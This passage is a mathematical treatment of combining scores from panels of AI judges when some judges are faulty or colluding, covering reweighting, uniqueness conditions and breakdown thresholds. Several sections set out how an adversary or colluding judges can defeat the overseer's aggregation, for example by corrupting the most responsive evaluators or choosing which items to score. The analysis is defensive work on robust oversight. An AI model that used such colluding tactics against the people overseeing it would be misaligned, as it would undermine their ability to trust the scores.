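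The theory applies as long as most of the evaluators have no error. The unknown qualities need not be sparse, so a panel can give every response a high score. Results about block-sparse signals therefore carry over to panels of evaluators, with the errors treated as the signal.

### Reweighting the evaluators

The sum of norms still differs from the count in one important way: a residual of 6 costs six times as much as a residual of 1. A few very wrong evaluators can therefore move the estimate away from the largest consistent subset. Kekatos and Giannakis reduce this effect by minimising

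Σ log(‖b_i − A_i x‖ + δ),

where δ is a small positive constant that keeps the logarithm finite when a residual is zero. The logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens. With δ = 0.1, and with costs measured from a residual of zero, a residual of 6 costs only about 1.7 times as much as a residual of 1. This is much closer to the count, which charges both the same.

The new objective is not convex, but a series of convex problems can reduce it:

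1. Set every weight w_i to 1.
2. Find the x that minimises Σ w_i ‖b_i − A_i x‖.
3. Set each w_i to 1/(‖b_i − A_i x‖ + δ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until x hardly changes.

The first round solves the ordinary relaxation. Each later round gives more weight to evaluators close to the current estimate and less to distant ones. Each weight is the slope of the logarithm at that evaluator's current residual. Because the logarithm is concave, its graph never rises above its tangents, so a step that lowers the sum of the tangents lowers the sum of the logarithms by at least as much.

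Suppose two judges report (2, 5) and three others report (7, 5), (5, 9) and (5, 1). The largest consistent subset is the pair at (2, 5). The other three judges disagree with one another, but their combined pull to the right is 2.2, which exceeds the pair's 2. The geometric median is therefore slightly to the right of the pair, at about (2.69, 5). With δ = 0.1, the distances from this point give each judge in the pair a weight of about 1.26 and each of the others a weight between 0.21 and 0.23. With these weights, the next round returns exactly (2, 5).

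The technique comes from compressed sensing. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization*, tested it on a signal with 512 entries, 130 of them nonzero, using 256 random measurements. Ordinary l1 minimisation set 15 of the nonzero entries to zero and gave nonzero values to 141 entries that should have been zero. After two rounds of reweighting, the reconstruction was perfect.

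Kekatos and Giannakis found a similar gain for sensors. They simulated 16 sensors with four readings each and 20 unknowns, using random matrices, and let the faulty sensors report random noise. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 runs in which the estimate fitted every consistent sensor.

| Method | 8 of 16 consistent | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
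| l1 over single equations | 0 | 11.3 | 90.6 | 100 |
| Sum of norms | 0.4 | 45.2 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Sum of norms, reweighted once | 50.3 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |

Keeping each sensor's equations together helped most when 10 sensors were consistent. In that case, a single reweighting raised the success rate from 45.2% to 99.0%. But the faulty sensors in these runs had nothing in common. Colluding evaluators would be a harder test, because reweighting gives more weight to whichever group is closest to the first estimate, even if that group is wrong.

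The method guarantees only a local optimum because a sum of logarithms can have several separate low points, and each round only improves on the current solution. For the scores 7, 7, 1, 3 and 4, the largest consistent subset is {7, 7}, but the first round returns the median, 4. With δ = 0.1, the score of 4 then gets a weight of 10, and each 7 gets about 0.32. Every later round returns 4 again, although the sum of logarithms is lower at 7.

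A smaller δ imitates the count more closely but makes the method more likely to get stuck, so Candès and colleagues recommend a value slightly below the expected size of the nonzero errors. In a simulation like the one above, Kekatos and Giannakis saw no real difference between values from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². In the example with the median of 4, no choice of δ helps, but a different starting point does, since a run that starts at 7 with δ = 0.1 stays there. One can therefore start from several points and keep the result that satisfies the most evaluators, but this doesn't prove that no larger consistent subset exists.

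## When does a consistent majority determine the answer?

A consistent majority determines the answer if the evaluators' questions overlap enough. When every evaluator scores every item, any majority is enough. When evaluators divide the work and q of them are bad, the panel must still be able to determine x after losing any 2q members. The convex relaxation needs a stronger condition, which is hard to check in general but very likely to hold for large panels with random questions.

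### Why half is the limit

Suppose four judges score a response 7, 7, 3 and 3. The reports favour neither 7 nor 3. Kekatos and Giannakis point out that this can happen whenever s ≤ k/2, because the panel then has room for two separate groups of s evaluators that fit different answers. More computation doesn't help, since both answers fit the reports equally well. A minority can still be the largest consistent group if the other evaluators disagree among themselves, as with the reports 7, 7, 1, 3 and 4, but they aren't guaranteed to disagree.

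The geometric median has the same limit. Acharya and colleagues show that its breakdown point on a panel of k judges is k/2, rounded up, divided by k. With 13 judges, seven bad ones are needed to move the estimate arbitrarily far. The proof uses the balance of forces from the previous section. If the estimate were very far from the good reports, they would all pull it in almost the same direction, with a combined force close to s. The bad reports can pull the other way with a force of at most q, which is less than s, so the estimate cannot come to rest there.

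No other translation-equivariant estimator has a higher breakdown point. An estimator is translation-equivariant if adding the same vector to every report adds that vector to the estimate, which rules out trivial methods such as always answering 5. Half is the limit because, when half of the reports lie very far from the other half, either half could be the correct one. An estimator that tolerated this many bad reports would have to be close to both halves, which is impossible.

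A breakdown point only describes when an estimate stays within some bound. Every estimate on a scale from 1 to 10 is bounded, even a useless one, so for AI judges, asking when a method recovers x exactly is more informative.

### When the answer is unique

Suppose that s > k/2. A group of evaluators determines x if different answers always lead to different correct reports from that group, or equivalently, if the group's stacked matrix has rank n. Kekatos and Giannakis prove a uniqueness lemma. Applied to unknown bad reports, it means that the reports leave only one possible answer, whatever the bad evaluators do, exactly when every set of 2s − k evaluators determines x.

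To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose that x and x′ each fit s of the k evaluators. The two groups share at least 2s − k evaluators, and for each of these, A_i x = b_i = A_i x′. If every set of 2s − k evaluators determines x, then x = x′.

Conversely, suppose that some set of 2s − k evaluators does not determine x. Then for some other answer x′, the correct reports from this set would be the same. Suppose the set gives those reports, q of the other 2q panel members report what is correct for x, and the remaining q report what is correct for x′. Each answer then fits at least (2s − k) + q = s evaluators, so either could be true with no more than q bad evaluators, and no method can tell which.

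This argument shows only that some sets of reports are ambiguous when the condition fails, although Kekatos and Giannakis word the lemma as if the condition were necessary for every set of reports. In the example with five reported differences, k = 5 and s = 3, so 2s − k = 1. A single difference can't determine two unknowns, so the condition fails. The original reports still had only one best answer, and the tie appeared only when evaluator 4's report changed.

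Since 2s − k = k − 2q, the condition means that we can delete any 2q evaluators and still determine x. We need to be able to delete two evaluators for each bad one, because a bad evaluator contributes nothing and can also cancel the evidence of a good one.

The remaining evaluators supply (2s − k)m equations, and they need at least n to determine n unknowns. Dividing (2s − k)m ≥ n by km gives 2β − 1 ≥ γ, or

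β ≥ (1 + γ)/2.

In the example γ is 0.4, so a guarantee requires at least 70% of the evaluators to be consistent, which means four of the five. Meeting this bound is not always enough, because some equations may be redundant.

If every evaluator scores every item, a single report determines x, and any majority satisfies the lemma. If each evaluator scores only some of the items, every item needs at least 2q + 1 scorers, because deleting 2q evaluators could otherwise remove all of an item's scores. A panel that may contain two bad evaluators needs at least five scores for each item.

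### Panels that compare responses

A lemma from Kekatos and Giannakis leads to a simple test for reported differences between responses, though they do not discuss such differences. We draw each response as a point and connect two points with a line if an evaluator compared those responses. With x_1 fixed at 0, the comparisons determine x if and only if the drawing is connected. If it is connected, we can find any response's value by adding up the differences along a path from response 1. Otherwise, we can raise all the values in a piece that doesn't contain response 1 by the same amount without changing any comparison.

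The comparisons made by any k − 2q evaluators must therefore connect all the responses. For example, if two of seven evaluators may be bad (k = 7, q = 2), the comparisons made by any three must connect all the responses.

Equivalently, however we divide the responses into two groups, at least 2q + 1 evaluators must have compared a response in one group with a response in the other. Suppose only four of the seven evaluators compared response 10 with any other response. Two of them could be bad and report differences that make its score 2 points too high. The false score would have as much support as the true one, and the other three evaluators would have no evidence about response 10.

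Counting equations can miss this kind of problem. Suppose each of the seven evaluators makes three comparisons among ten responses. There are nine unknowns, and any three evaluators supply nine comparisons, so the panel just meets the bound β ≥ (1 + γ)/2, with both sides equal to 5/7. But at least five evaluators must include each response in their comparisons, which requires 50 evaluator-response pairs. Three comparisons involve at most six responses, so seven evaluators provide at most 42 pairs. To reach 50, each evaluator would have to make at least four comparisons.

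### When the relaxation finds the same answer

The uniqueness lemma concerns the exact problem. The relaxation adds up distances, so it also matters how strongly each evaluator's residual responds when the candidate answer changes. If the answer moves from x to x + u, the correct report of evaluator i changes by A_i u. Kekatos and Giannakis require that, for every nonzero u and every group S of s evaluators,

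Σ_{i in S} ‖A_i u‖ > Σ_{i not in S} ‖A_i u‖.

The range-space condition requires that, for any change in the answer, the q evaluators that respond most strongly account for less than half of the total response. It is named after the range of A, the set of all vectors Au. The condition is necessary and sufficient for the relaxation to recover x whatever the bad evaluators report. This theorem is closely related to an earlier result by Stojnic, Parvaresh and Hassibi on block-sparse signals.

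The proof of sufficiency compares the total distance at x with the total distance at x + u. Let S be the consistent evaluators and let r_i be the residual of a bad evaluator at x. The total distance at x is Σ ‖r_i‖ over the bad evaluators, since the others have zero residuals. At x + u:

- Each consistent evaluator has the residual −A_i u, which adds ‖A_i u‖ to the total.
- Each bad evaluator has the residual r_i − A_i u. By the triangle inequality, its length is at least ‖r_i‖ − ‖A_i u‖.

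Moving from x to x + u therefore changes the total distance by at least

Σ_{i in S} ‖A_i u‖ − Σ_{i not in S} ‖A_i u‖,

which is positive by the range-space condition. Every move away from x increases the total, so x is the only solution.

If the condition fails for some u, the bad evaluators can report what would be correct for x + u. The total distance at x is then the sum of ‖A_i u‖ over the bad evaluators, and the total distance at x + u is the same sum over the good evaluators. The second total is no larger than the first, so the relaxation may return the false answer x + u.

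When every evaluator scores every item, they all respond equally to any change, so a simple majority satisfies the condition. A majority can fail to satisfy it when evaluators use different scales. Suppose two judges score a response out of 10 and a third scores it out of 30, so the third judge's correct report for a response of quality x is 3x. If the true quality is 7, and the first two judges report 7 but the third reports 9, the third report corresponds to a quality of 3. The first two judges form the largest consistent subset. But the relaxation minimizes total distance, which is 12 at x = 7 and only 8 at x = 3, so it returns 3. Dividing the third judge's equation by 3 puts all the judges on one scale and restores the correct answer.

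The range-space condition depends on the questions but not on the reports, so in principle we can assess a panel's design before collecting any scores. The choice of zero point for comparisons makes no difference. Kekatos and Giannakis also note that the guarantee still holds if we add known limits on x, such as a range from 1 to 10.

### Checking the condition

Kekatos and Giannakis consider the range-space condition impossible to check in practice. For a given u, we only have to sort the evaluators by ‖A_i u‖ and look at the top q. But there are infinitely many directions u, and finding the worst one is not a convex problem.

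The problem is difficult even with one score per evaluator. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, proved that computing the largest share of the total response that q evaluators can have is NP-hard. The relaxation is safe exactly when this share is below 1/2. They left open whether deciding if the share is below 1/2 is also hard.

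With few unknowns, however, an exact check is practical. Sharon, Wright and Ma show in *Minimum Sum of Distances Estimator* that, for single scores and n unknowns, it is enough to test the finite set of directions in which n − 1 evaluators with linearly independent questions do not respond. For each direction, their algorithm counts how many of the most responsive evaluators it takes to reach half of the total response. The smallest count is the number of bad evaluators at which the guarantee fails. For 50 evaluators and three unknowns there are at most 1,225 directions to test, but for 26 unknowns there could be about 10^14.

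The relaxation can tolerate far fewer bad evaluators than the exact method. Sharon and colleagues fitted a line with unknown slope and height to 40 points, each of which acts like an evaluator with one score. Any two points at different positions determine a line, so by the uniqueness lemma the exact method can tolerate 19 bad points. The relaxation can fail with 10 bad points if they are the 10 leftmost. If the points are evenly spaced and the line pivots about a point three quarters of the way along from the left, the leftmost quarter of the points accounts for half of the total movement, because these points are furthest from the pivot.

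With the nine leftmost points corrupted, the relaxation still found a good line. A common alternative, which repeatedly fits by least squares and discards the worst-fitting points, did not find one because its initial fit was so distorted that it favoured some of the corrupted points.

When each evaluator reports one difference between two responses, the relaxation has the same guarantee as the exact problem. We only need to test directions that raise one group of responses by a fixed amount and leave the rest unchanged. Such a direction changes every comparison between the two groups by the same amount and leaves all other comparisons unchanged. Both the relaxation and the exact problem are therefore safe exactly when at least 2q + 1 comparisons cross every division of the responses into two groups. Standard minimum-cut algorithms quickly find the division with the fewest crossings, even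 for large panels. In the example with five differences, only three comparisons link response 2 to the others, so the guarantee covers one bad evaluator. The relaxation succeeded with two because of the particular errors they made.

### A guarantee for random questions

Although the range-space condition is hard to check for a particular panel, Kekatos and Giannakis prove that it is very likely to hold for a large random one. They assume that every entry of A is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, so each score concerns a random weighted combination of all the unknowns. The theorem requires

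β > (1 + √γ)/2.

Let c_0 = ½((2β − 1)/√γ − 1)² and choose any α between 0 and 1. If

m ≥ β ln(e/β) / ((1 − α) c_0 γ),

then x is the unique solution of the relaxation with probability greater than

1 − e^(−α c_0 n + o(n)).

The o(n) term becomes negligible compared with n as n grows, with k and γ fixed. The probability is over the random questions. Once the condition holds, the result holds whatever the bad evaluators report.

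For a typical direction u of length 1, each ‖A_i u‖ is about √m, so the sum over the s good evaluators exceeds the sum over the q bad ones by about (2s − k)√m. In the worst direction, this margin can be smaller by about √(kn). It stays positive if (2s − k)√m > √(kn). Dividing by k√m gives the threshold for β, 2β − 1 > √γ.

The table compares this threshold with the minimum for a unique answer. The relaxation needs a larger majority, although the gap shrinks when there are many scores per unknown.

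| γ | Minimum β for a unique answer | β that the relaxation must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

For β = 0.8 and γ = 0.04, c_0 = ½(0.6/0.2 − 1)² = 2. We then need m ≥ 12.2/(1 − α), so each evaluator must give at least 13 scores. With k = 50 and m = 13, the panel reports 650 scores about n = 26 unknowns, and 10 of the 50 evaluators may be bad. With m = 13, α can be at most about 0.059. If we ignore the o(n) term, the probability of success is then at least 95%.

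But the theorem is asymptotic, and with 26 unknowns we can't ignore that term. Using exact averages for m = 13 and n = 26 in the proof, instead of their large-n approximations, lowers the guarantee to about 47%. Most of this weakness comes from a crude step that adds up the probability of failure over every possible group of 40 good evaluators. There are about 10^10 such groups, but the proof bounds their number by about 2 × 10^21. With the correct number, the same argument puts the probability of failure below about 3 in a trillion. The stated requirement on m can therefore be much stricter than necessary.

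The theorem requires more than a few scores per evaluator. When m is small, the lengths ‖A_i u‖ vary widely, and a few evaluators can account for much of the total. Sharon and colleagues note that with single scores and random matrices, the tolerable fraction of bad evaluators is normally below a third. As m grows, the lengths become more alike, so the limit can approach one half.

Real panels of AI judges rarely answer such questions. Their matrices mostly contain zeros and ones, for example when a judge scores three of the ten responses. The theorem shows how the required majority depends on γ, but for a real panel it is safer to count how many judges scored each item or how many comparisons were made across each division.

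### Simulations without noise

Kekatos and Giannakis tested the threshold with random matrices, varying the number of evaluators and the consistent fraction. They ran each combination 100 times and counted a run as successful if every entry of the estimate was within 10⁻⁴ of the truth. Combinations above the curve β = (1 + √γ)/2 succeeded reliably, even for moderate n. This is a mild test of the theorem because the bad evaluators reported only random noise, while the guarantee covers any reports.

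They then compared the methods on the panel from the previous section, which had 16 evaluators, four scores from each, and 20 unknowns. The noise was as large on average as the correct reports, so the bad evaluators did not stand out by the size of their scores. A method classified an evaluator as reliable if none of the evaluator's four residuals exceeded 10⁻⁴. The table gives the detection rates over 1,000 runs, in per cent.

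| Method | 8 of 16 consistent | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 50.0 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 100 |
| l1 over single equations | 51.4 | 46.3 | 94.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of norms | 53.5 | 67.4 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of norms, reweighted once | 81.5 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Kekatos and Giannakis describe these figures as probabilities of successful classification, but they appear to be the average share of evaluators that each method classified correctly. Least squares spreads the errors over all evaluators, so it rejects the whole panel whenever any evaluator is bad. It then classifies only the bad evaluators correctly, so its rate equals the fraction that are bad, which is 37.5% when 6 of 16 are bad. A rate near 50% in the first column is therefore not a sign of success. The rates in the previous section's table are lower because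 they count only runs in which the estimate fitted every consistent evaluator.

For this panel γ = 20/64, or about 0.31. A unique answer is guaranteed only with at least 11 consistent evaluators, and the Gaussian threshold requires at least 13. Yet the relaxation classified 99.6% correctly with 12, and the reweighted version classified 99.3% correctly with 10. With 10 consistent evaluators, 2s − k = 4, and four evaluators supply just 16 equations for 20 unknowns, so suitably chosen false reports could have made the answer ambiguous. Random noise almost never does this, because although any five evaluators can fit some common answer with their 20 equations, a sixth will almost certainly contradict it unless all six are good.

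Sharon and colleagues also found that recovery can continue beyond the guaranteed limit. They simulated a vehicle that estimated its position from satellite readings, some of them wrong by up to 400 metres. The relaxation's breakdown point was four to six corrupted readings, depending on how the vehicle moved, and the number of corrupted readings sometimes exceeded it. The average position error was still 9 metres, compared with 30 metres for a standard Kalman filter. As in the evaluator simulations, the errors were random rather than chosen to support a particular false answer.

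## Does recovery still hold when an adversary chooses the errors?

Recovery can still hold when an adversary studies every question before choosing the false reports, but it tolerates fewer bad evaluators than with random errors. In a standard model with one score per evaluator, the relaxation can fail once 24% of the evaluators are bad. It can tolerate almost any fraction below 100% if the bad evaluators and the directions of their errors are chosen independently of the questions. The adversary gains most by choosing which evaluators to corrupt and pointing their errors towards one false answer, while making the errors larger does not help it against the relaxation.

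### One score from 100 evaluators

Suppose 100 evaluators score one response. Twenty are honest and report 7, and the other 80 are bad. If each bad evaluator is equally likely to score too high or too low, about 40 scores fall on each side of 7. The median is the average of the 50th and 51st scores in order of size. Both are 7 exactly when between 31 and 49 of the bad scores are below 7, which happens 96.7% of the time. With 1,000 evaluators and the same proportions, the median is practically always 7.

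Whether the median is correct depends on the direction of the errors but not on their size, because a score of 8 and a score of 8,000 both count as one score above 7. If 50 bad evaluators report more than 7, then in ascending order the 50th score is at least 7 and the 51st is above 7, so the median is too high whatever the other 30 bad evaluators report.

Errors can lean one way without any adversary. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 10 and each bad evaluator picks one of the nine wrong scores at random. Six of the nine are below 7, so the median is 7 only about 18% of the time. The exact method does much better. About nine evaluators pick each wrong score, so the 20 scores of 7 form the largest group more than 99% of the time.

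Collusion reverses the comparison between the exact method and the median. If 21 bad evaluators agree to report 9, the exact method returns 9, because the colluders outnumber the honest evaluators. The median is still 7 about 40% of the time if the other 59 bad evaluators err up or down at random. An adversary therefore needs 21 colluders to defeat the exact method, but 50 to be sure of defeating the median. An adversary can defeat neither method if more than half of the panel is honest.

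### What the adversary controls

With several unknowns, the adversary may control the size of the errors, their direction, the choice of bad evaluators, or the questions themselves. The sharpest results assume that each evaluator gives one score (m = 1), which makes the sum-of-norms relaxation the same as l1 regression. They also assume that the entries of A are independent standard normal draws and that the panel has many more scores than unknowns, so γ is close to zero.

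The table shows how much the order of events matters. Below each threshold, l1 regression recovers x with overwhelming probability if there are enough scores per unknown.

| Fixed before anyone draws the questions | Chosen after seeing the questions | Threshold for the bad fraction ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bad evaluators, directions and sizes | 0.239 |
| Bad evaluators | Directions and sizes | 0.5 |
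| Bad evaluators and directions | Sizes | 1 |

*The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) proved both the worst-case threshold of 0.239 and the threshold of 0.5. It studies how private a database can be when someone tries to reconstruct confidential records from the answers to many random questions, and a curator falsifies some answers to prevent this. If the curator answers more than 76.1% of the questions accurately, l1 regression can reconstruct the records, however false the other answers are.

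*The Limits of Error Correction with l_p Decoding* (Wang, Xu and Tang, 2010) extends the analysis to a family of methods that includes l1 regression. It also compares the worst-case threshold with the fixed-sign threshold, which is 1 for l1 regression.

### Why 24% can be enough

By the previous section's range-space condition, l1 regression is safe if, for every change u in the answer, the q most responsive evaluators account for less than half of the total response. With Gaussian questions and a change u of length 1, each response A_i u is a standard normal draw, so some evaluators respond much more strongly than others.

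Evaluators whose responses exceed t in absolute value contribute a fraction e^(−t²/2) of the total absolute response. This fraction is one half at t = √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, and 23.9% of standard normal draws are further from zero than that. On average, these evaluators respond about three times as strongly as the rest.

An adversary that controls more than 23.9% of the panel can exploit this imbalance:

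1. It chooses any false answer x′ and computes u = x′ − x.
2. It corrupts the evaluators with the largest responses |A_i u|.
3. It makes them report what would be correct for x′.

Suppose the panel has 1,000 evaluators, u has length 1, and the adversary corrupts the 250 most responsive ones. The total distance is about 412 at the true answer and 386 at the false one, so l1 regression does not return the true answer, even though three quarters of the evaluators support it. Dwork and colleagues conclude that, above the threshold, the adversary can make l1 regression return any answer it chooses.

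Below the threshold, a proof of safety has to cover every u, because the adversary may search for the most damaging one after seeing the questions. For a single direction, the probability that the most responsive evaluators account for too large a share falls exponentially as the number of evaluators grows. Dwork and colleagues apply this to a finite set of directions chosen so that every other direction is close to one of them. The number of directions needed grows exponentially with n, but if k is a large enough multiple of n, the total probability of failure is still close to zero. Every other change is a sum of changes in these directions with rapidly shrinking weights, so the result extends to all u.

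The number of scores per unknown required by this proof grows roughly as 2π/(0.239 − ρ)³, reaching about 100,000 when 20% of evaluators are bad (ρ = 0.2). A sharper proof might require far fewer.

Uneven responses do not weaken the exact method in this way. As γ approaches zero, it tolerates any bad fraction below one half, so replacing the count with distances lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.239. Wang and colleagues studied intermediate methods, which minimise Σ |r_i|^p for some p between 0 and 1. Raising the responses to a small power makes them more equal, so the most responsive evaluators account for a smaller share of the total. The worst-case threshold rises from 0.239 at p = 1 to about 0.34 at p = 1/2, and approaches 0.5 as p falls to 0. But for p < 1 the problem is not convex, and these thresholds assume that the solver finds the global minimum.

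### When the errors ignore the questions

If the adversary must choose the bad evaluators before seeing the questions, it cannot pick the most responsive ones. The bad evaluators then respond no more strongly than the others on average, so they account for half of the total response only when they make up half of the panel, which is why the threshold is 0.5.

Now suppose the adversary must also decide in advance whether each bad evaluator errs upwards or downwards. For any change u to the true answer, about half of the bad evaluators' residuals grow and at most half shrink. These changes roughly cancel because l1 regression weights each unit of residual equally. The honest evaluators' residuals all grow from zero, so the total distance increases and the true answer minimises it. With enough scores per unknown, this works for any bad fraction below 1, whatever the sizes of the errors. Dwork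 and colleagues proved a similar result for random errors drawn from distributions symmetric around zero, which matches the example of 80 bad evaluators erring up or down at random.

For 0 < p < 1, the fixed-sign threshold is only 2/3, although the same methods beat l1 regression in the worst case. The reason is that these methods charge very little for making a large residual slightly larger. With p = 1/2, increasing a residual from 10,000 to 10,001 costs 0.005, while reducing a residual from 1 to 0 saves 1. The adversary can therefore choose the sizes as follows:

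- Where moving to the false answer would make a residual grow, it makes the error enormous, so that the growth costs almost nothing.
- Where the move would make a residual shrink, it chooses the size so that the residual disappears completely at the false answer.

About half of the bad evaluators then agree exactly on the false answer. They outnumber the honest evaluators when ρ/2 > 1 − ρ, or ρ > 2/3. Wang and colleagues stress that this comparison depends on their definition of success, which requires recovery for every choice of sizes. If the sizes are drawn at random, a method with p < 1 may do better.

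### Why a lenient panel is still dangerous

The fixed-sign threshold of 1 applies to Gaussian questions, which give each unknown a positive or negative weight with equal probability, so errors that all point upwards do not support any particular false answer. When evaluators score a response directly, as in the first example, every weight is 1, and upward errors all support a higher quality. This is why 50 evaluators that all erred upwards were enough to defeat the median there. A panel of lenient judges can therefore have the same effect as an adversary without seeing anything in advance.

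The overseer, who combines the scores, can sometimes restore the balance between high and low errors by varying the questions. Suppose the response's true quality is 7 and the 80 bad evaluators add 2 to every number they report. The overseer asks half of them, and half of the 20 honest evaluators, how good the response is. It asks the rest how bad the response is, on a reversed scale where a quality of 7 should receive a 4. Forty bad evaluators report a quality of 9, and the other 40 report a badness of 6, equivalent to a quality of 5. The 20 honest reports all correspond to 7, which lies between them, so the median is correct. The exact method fails because the 40 evaluators who agree on 5 and the 40 who agree on 9 each outnumber the honest ones.

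Swapping the order of two responses works the same way against a judge that prefers whichever comes first. But this technique only helps with biases tied to the form of the question, because a judge that overrates a particular response will do so under either wording and in either position.

Balanced questions need not be Gaussian. Oymak and Tropp (2015), in *Universality Laws for Randomized Dimension Reduction, with Applications*, studied when a random matrix sends some point of a fixed set to zero, a question that underlies many recovery problems, including decoding with sparse errors. They proved that the change from failure to success occurs in essentially the same place for many kinds of random matrix, even if most entries are zero. Their result requires the entries to be independent and symmetric around zero, but ordinary scores are not symmetric.

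The set must also stay fixed while the matrix varies, so the result does not cover an adversary that reacts to the questions. Dwork and colleagues note that the worst-case threshold, which applies to such an adversary, is lower when every matrix entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For example, if six unknowns all rise by 1, each evaluator's response is a sum of six random signs. On average, 7 out of 32 evaluators have a response of 4 or 6 in absolute value, and they account for exactly half of the total absolute response, so the threshold is at most 21.9%.

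### Why experiments gave higher figures

Early experiments made l1 regression look safer than it is. Candes and Tao proved that it corrects arbitrary errors in up to 0.036% of the scores when there are four scores per unknown, and up to 0.023% when there are two. They called these bounds overly pessimistic. In their experiments, l1 regression recovered the answer with up to about 34% of the scores wrong at four scores per unknown, and 17% at two.

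No l1 method can tolerate an error rate of 34% in the worst case with Gaussian questions, since the threshold is 23.9% even with unlimited scores per unknown. Dwork and colleagues suggested that the errors in similar experiments by other researchers were less harmful because nobody had chosen them to fit the questions. The same caution applies to the simulations by Kekatos and Giannakis in the previous two sections, where faulty sensors reported random noise. Such tests show how a method performs with broken evaluators, but a test of resistance to attack must search for the most damaging errors.

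### More scores per evaluator

If each evaluator gives many scores, an adversary that corrupts whole evaluators gains much less from choosing the responsive ones. A single response may be unusually large by chance, but an evaluator's combined response ‖A_i u‖ averages out this variation. With m Gaussian questions, ‖A_i u‖ is usually close to √m, so the evaluators' combined responses differ less, in proportion to their size, as m grows.

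The calculation that gave 23.9% extends to any m. The squared response is distributed as χ²_m, the sum of the squares of m independent standard normal draws. With many more evaluators than unknowns, the worst-case threshold for the sum-of-norms relaxation is the probability that χ²_m exceeds the median of χ²_(m+1).

| Scores per evaluator (m) | Tolerable fraction of bad evaluators |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9% |
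| 2 | 30.6% |
| 4 | 36.1% |
| 10 | 41.1% |
| 100 | 47.2% |

For larger m, the threshold is about 0.5 − 0.28/√m. In the Gaussian theorem from the previous section, the threshold also approaches one half when m is large and γ is small. That theorem holds even if an adversary chooses both the bad evaluators and their reports after seeing the questions, because it assumes randomness only in the matrix.

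Most of the gain in the table comes from restricting the adversary to whole evaluators. With m = 10, l1 regression on the separate scores would also tolerate between 40% and 41% bad evaluators, compared with 41.1% for the sum of norms. Grouping the equations helps more against random errors, as the simulations by Kekatos and Giannakis showed.

The restriction is realistic if someone has taken control of certain evaluators, but less so if errors depend on the item. Suppose 100 evaluators give ten scores each. An adversary who can alter individual scores could make half the panel inconsistent with the truth by changing one score from each of 50 evaluators, or 5% of all scores. The guarantee for whole evaluators would no longer apply, but 5% is still well below the worst-case threshold of 23.9% for separate Gaussian scores.

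### Who chooses the questions

All these thresholds assume that the overseer sets the questions. If a bad evaluator can choose its own matrix A_i, it may be able to change the result alone. Suppose 99 honest evaluators score a response 7. Another evaluator claims to have measured 100 times the quality and reports 300, which corresponds to a quality of 3. At x = 7, its absolute residual is 400 and the others are zero, so the total is 400. At x = 3, its residual is zero and the others add up to 99 × 4 = 396. l1 regression minimizes this total, so it returns 3.

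Statisticians call this kind of influence leverage. It depends on the question an evaluator answers, not on the size of its error. The exact method still returns 7 here because 99 evaluators agree on it. The overseer can remove this kind of leverage from the relaxation by putting all evaluators on the same scale.

An evaluator can also gain influence by choosing which items to score, and rescaling doesn't prevent this. Suppose there are 100 evaluators and 100 responses, each evaluator scores ten responses, and 20 of the evaluators collude. If the overseer assigns the responses at random, each response receives on average eight honest scores and two false ones. If the colluders can choose, all 20 can score the same ten responses and outvote the honest evaluators on those ten. This attack defeats both the exact method and the relaxation.

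Even with random assignment, the colluders will match or outnumber the honest evaluators on about three of the 100 responses. To guarantee an honest majority on every response, the overseer would need at least 41 scores for each, because 20 could be false.

If an adversary sees the assignment before deciding whom to corrupt, it needs only six of the ten evaluators assigned to a response to control a majority of the scores. The overseer should therefore draw the assignment after fixing the panel's membership and keep it secret until the scores are in. Letting evaluators skip items partly undoes this protection, because colluders can then save their scores for the responses they want to influence.

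### Sensors under attack

Engineers who protect industrial control systems face almost the same problem. They need to estimate the state of a physical system when some of its sensors report false readings, a task called secure state estimation. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) cites a real attack as motivation. In January 2000, an attacker broke into the controls of a sewage system in Queensland, Australia, and released a million litres of sewage into a river, a park and hotel grounds.

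In the version without noise, the state changes from one time step to the next by a known linear rule, and the unknown x is the initial state. Each of k sensors gives one reading at each of m time steps. Every correct reading is a known linear function of x, so a sensor's correct readings together form a report b_i = A_i x. The attacker controls the same q sensors throughout and can make them report anything.

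Fawzi and colleagues prove that recovery is possible for every such attack exactly when any nonzero change in the initial state would alter the readings of more than 2q sensors. In *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014) give an equivalent condition, which is that the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any 2q are removed. The two are equivalent because a change that affected at most 2q sensors would be undetectable once those sensors were removed. The previous section's uniqueness lemma gives the same rule for evaluators.

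For almost all linear systems, n time steps are enough to withstand the maximum possible number of attacks, which is the largest whole number q below k/2. With 20 sensors, that is nine attacks. Later readings never increase the number a system can withstand, because the linear rule makes them depend on the first n. Some systems can withstand fewer attacks, and calculating the exact number is hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues show that engineers can often raise a weak system to the maximum by changing how its local controller responds to the state. The overseer of an AI panel has a simpler option, which is to change the questions directly.

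Fawzi and colleagues also find that the sum-of-norms relaxation withstands q attacks exactly when the range-space condition holds. The relaxation therefore needs a sufficiently even response across sensors, while the exact method only needs enough sensors to respond at all. *An Optimal Graph-Search Method for Secure State Estimation* (Luo, Pajic and Zavlanos, 2019) points out that relaxed methods can return a wrong state and often classify intact sensors as attacked. On an AI panel, the corresponding mistake would be to discard honest judges.

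In several simulations by Shoukry and colleagues, the relaxation gave wrong estimates. But the attacker controlled half of the sensors, and no method can guarantee a correct estimate when that many sensors are compromised. These failures therefore don't show how much worse the relaxation does than an exact method when the exact method is guaranteed to succeed.

Their own algorithm keeps the exact problem and searches it efficiently:

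1. A logic solver proposes a set of sensors that might all be intact.
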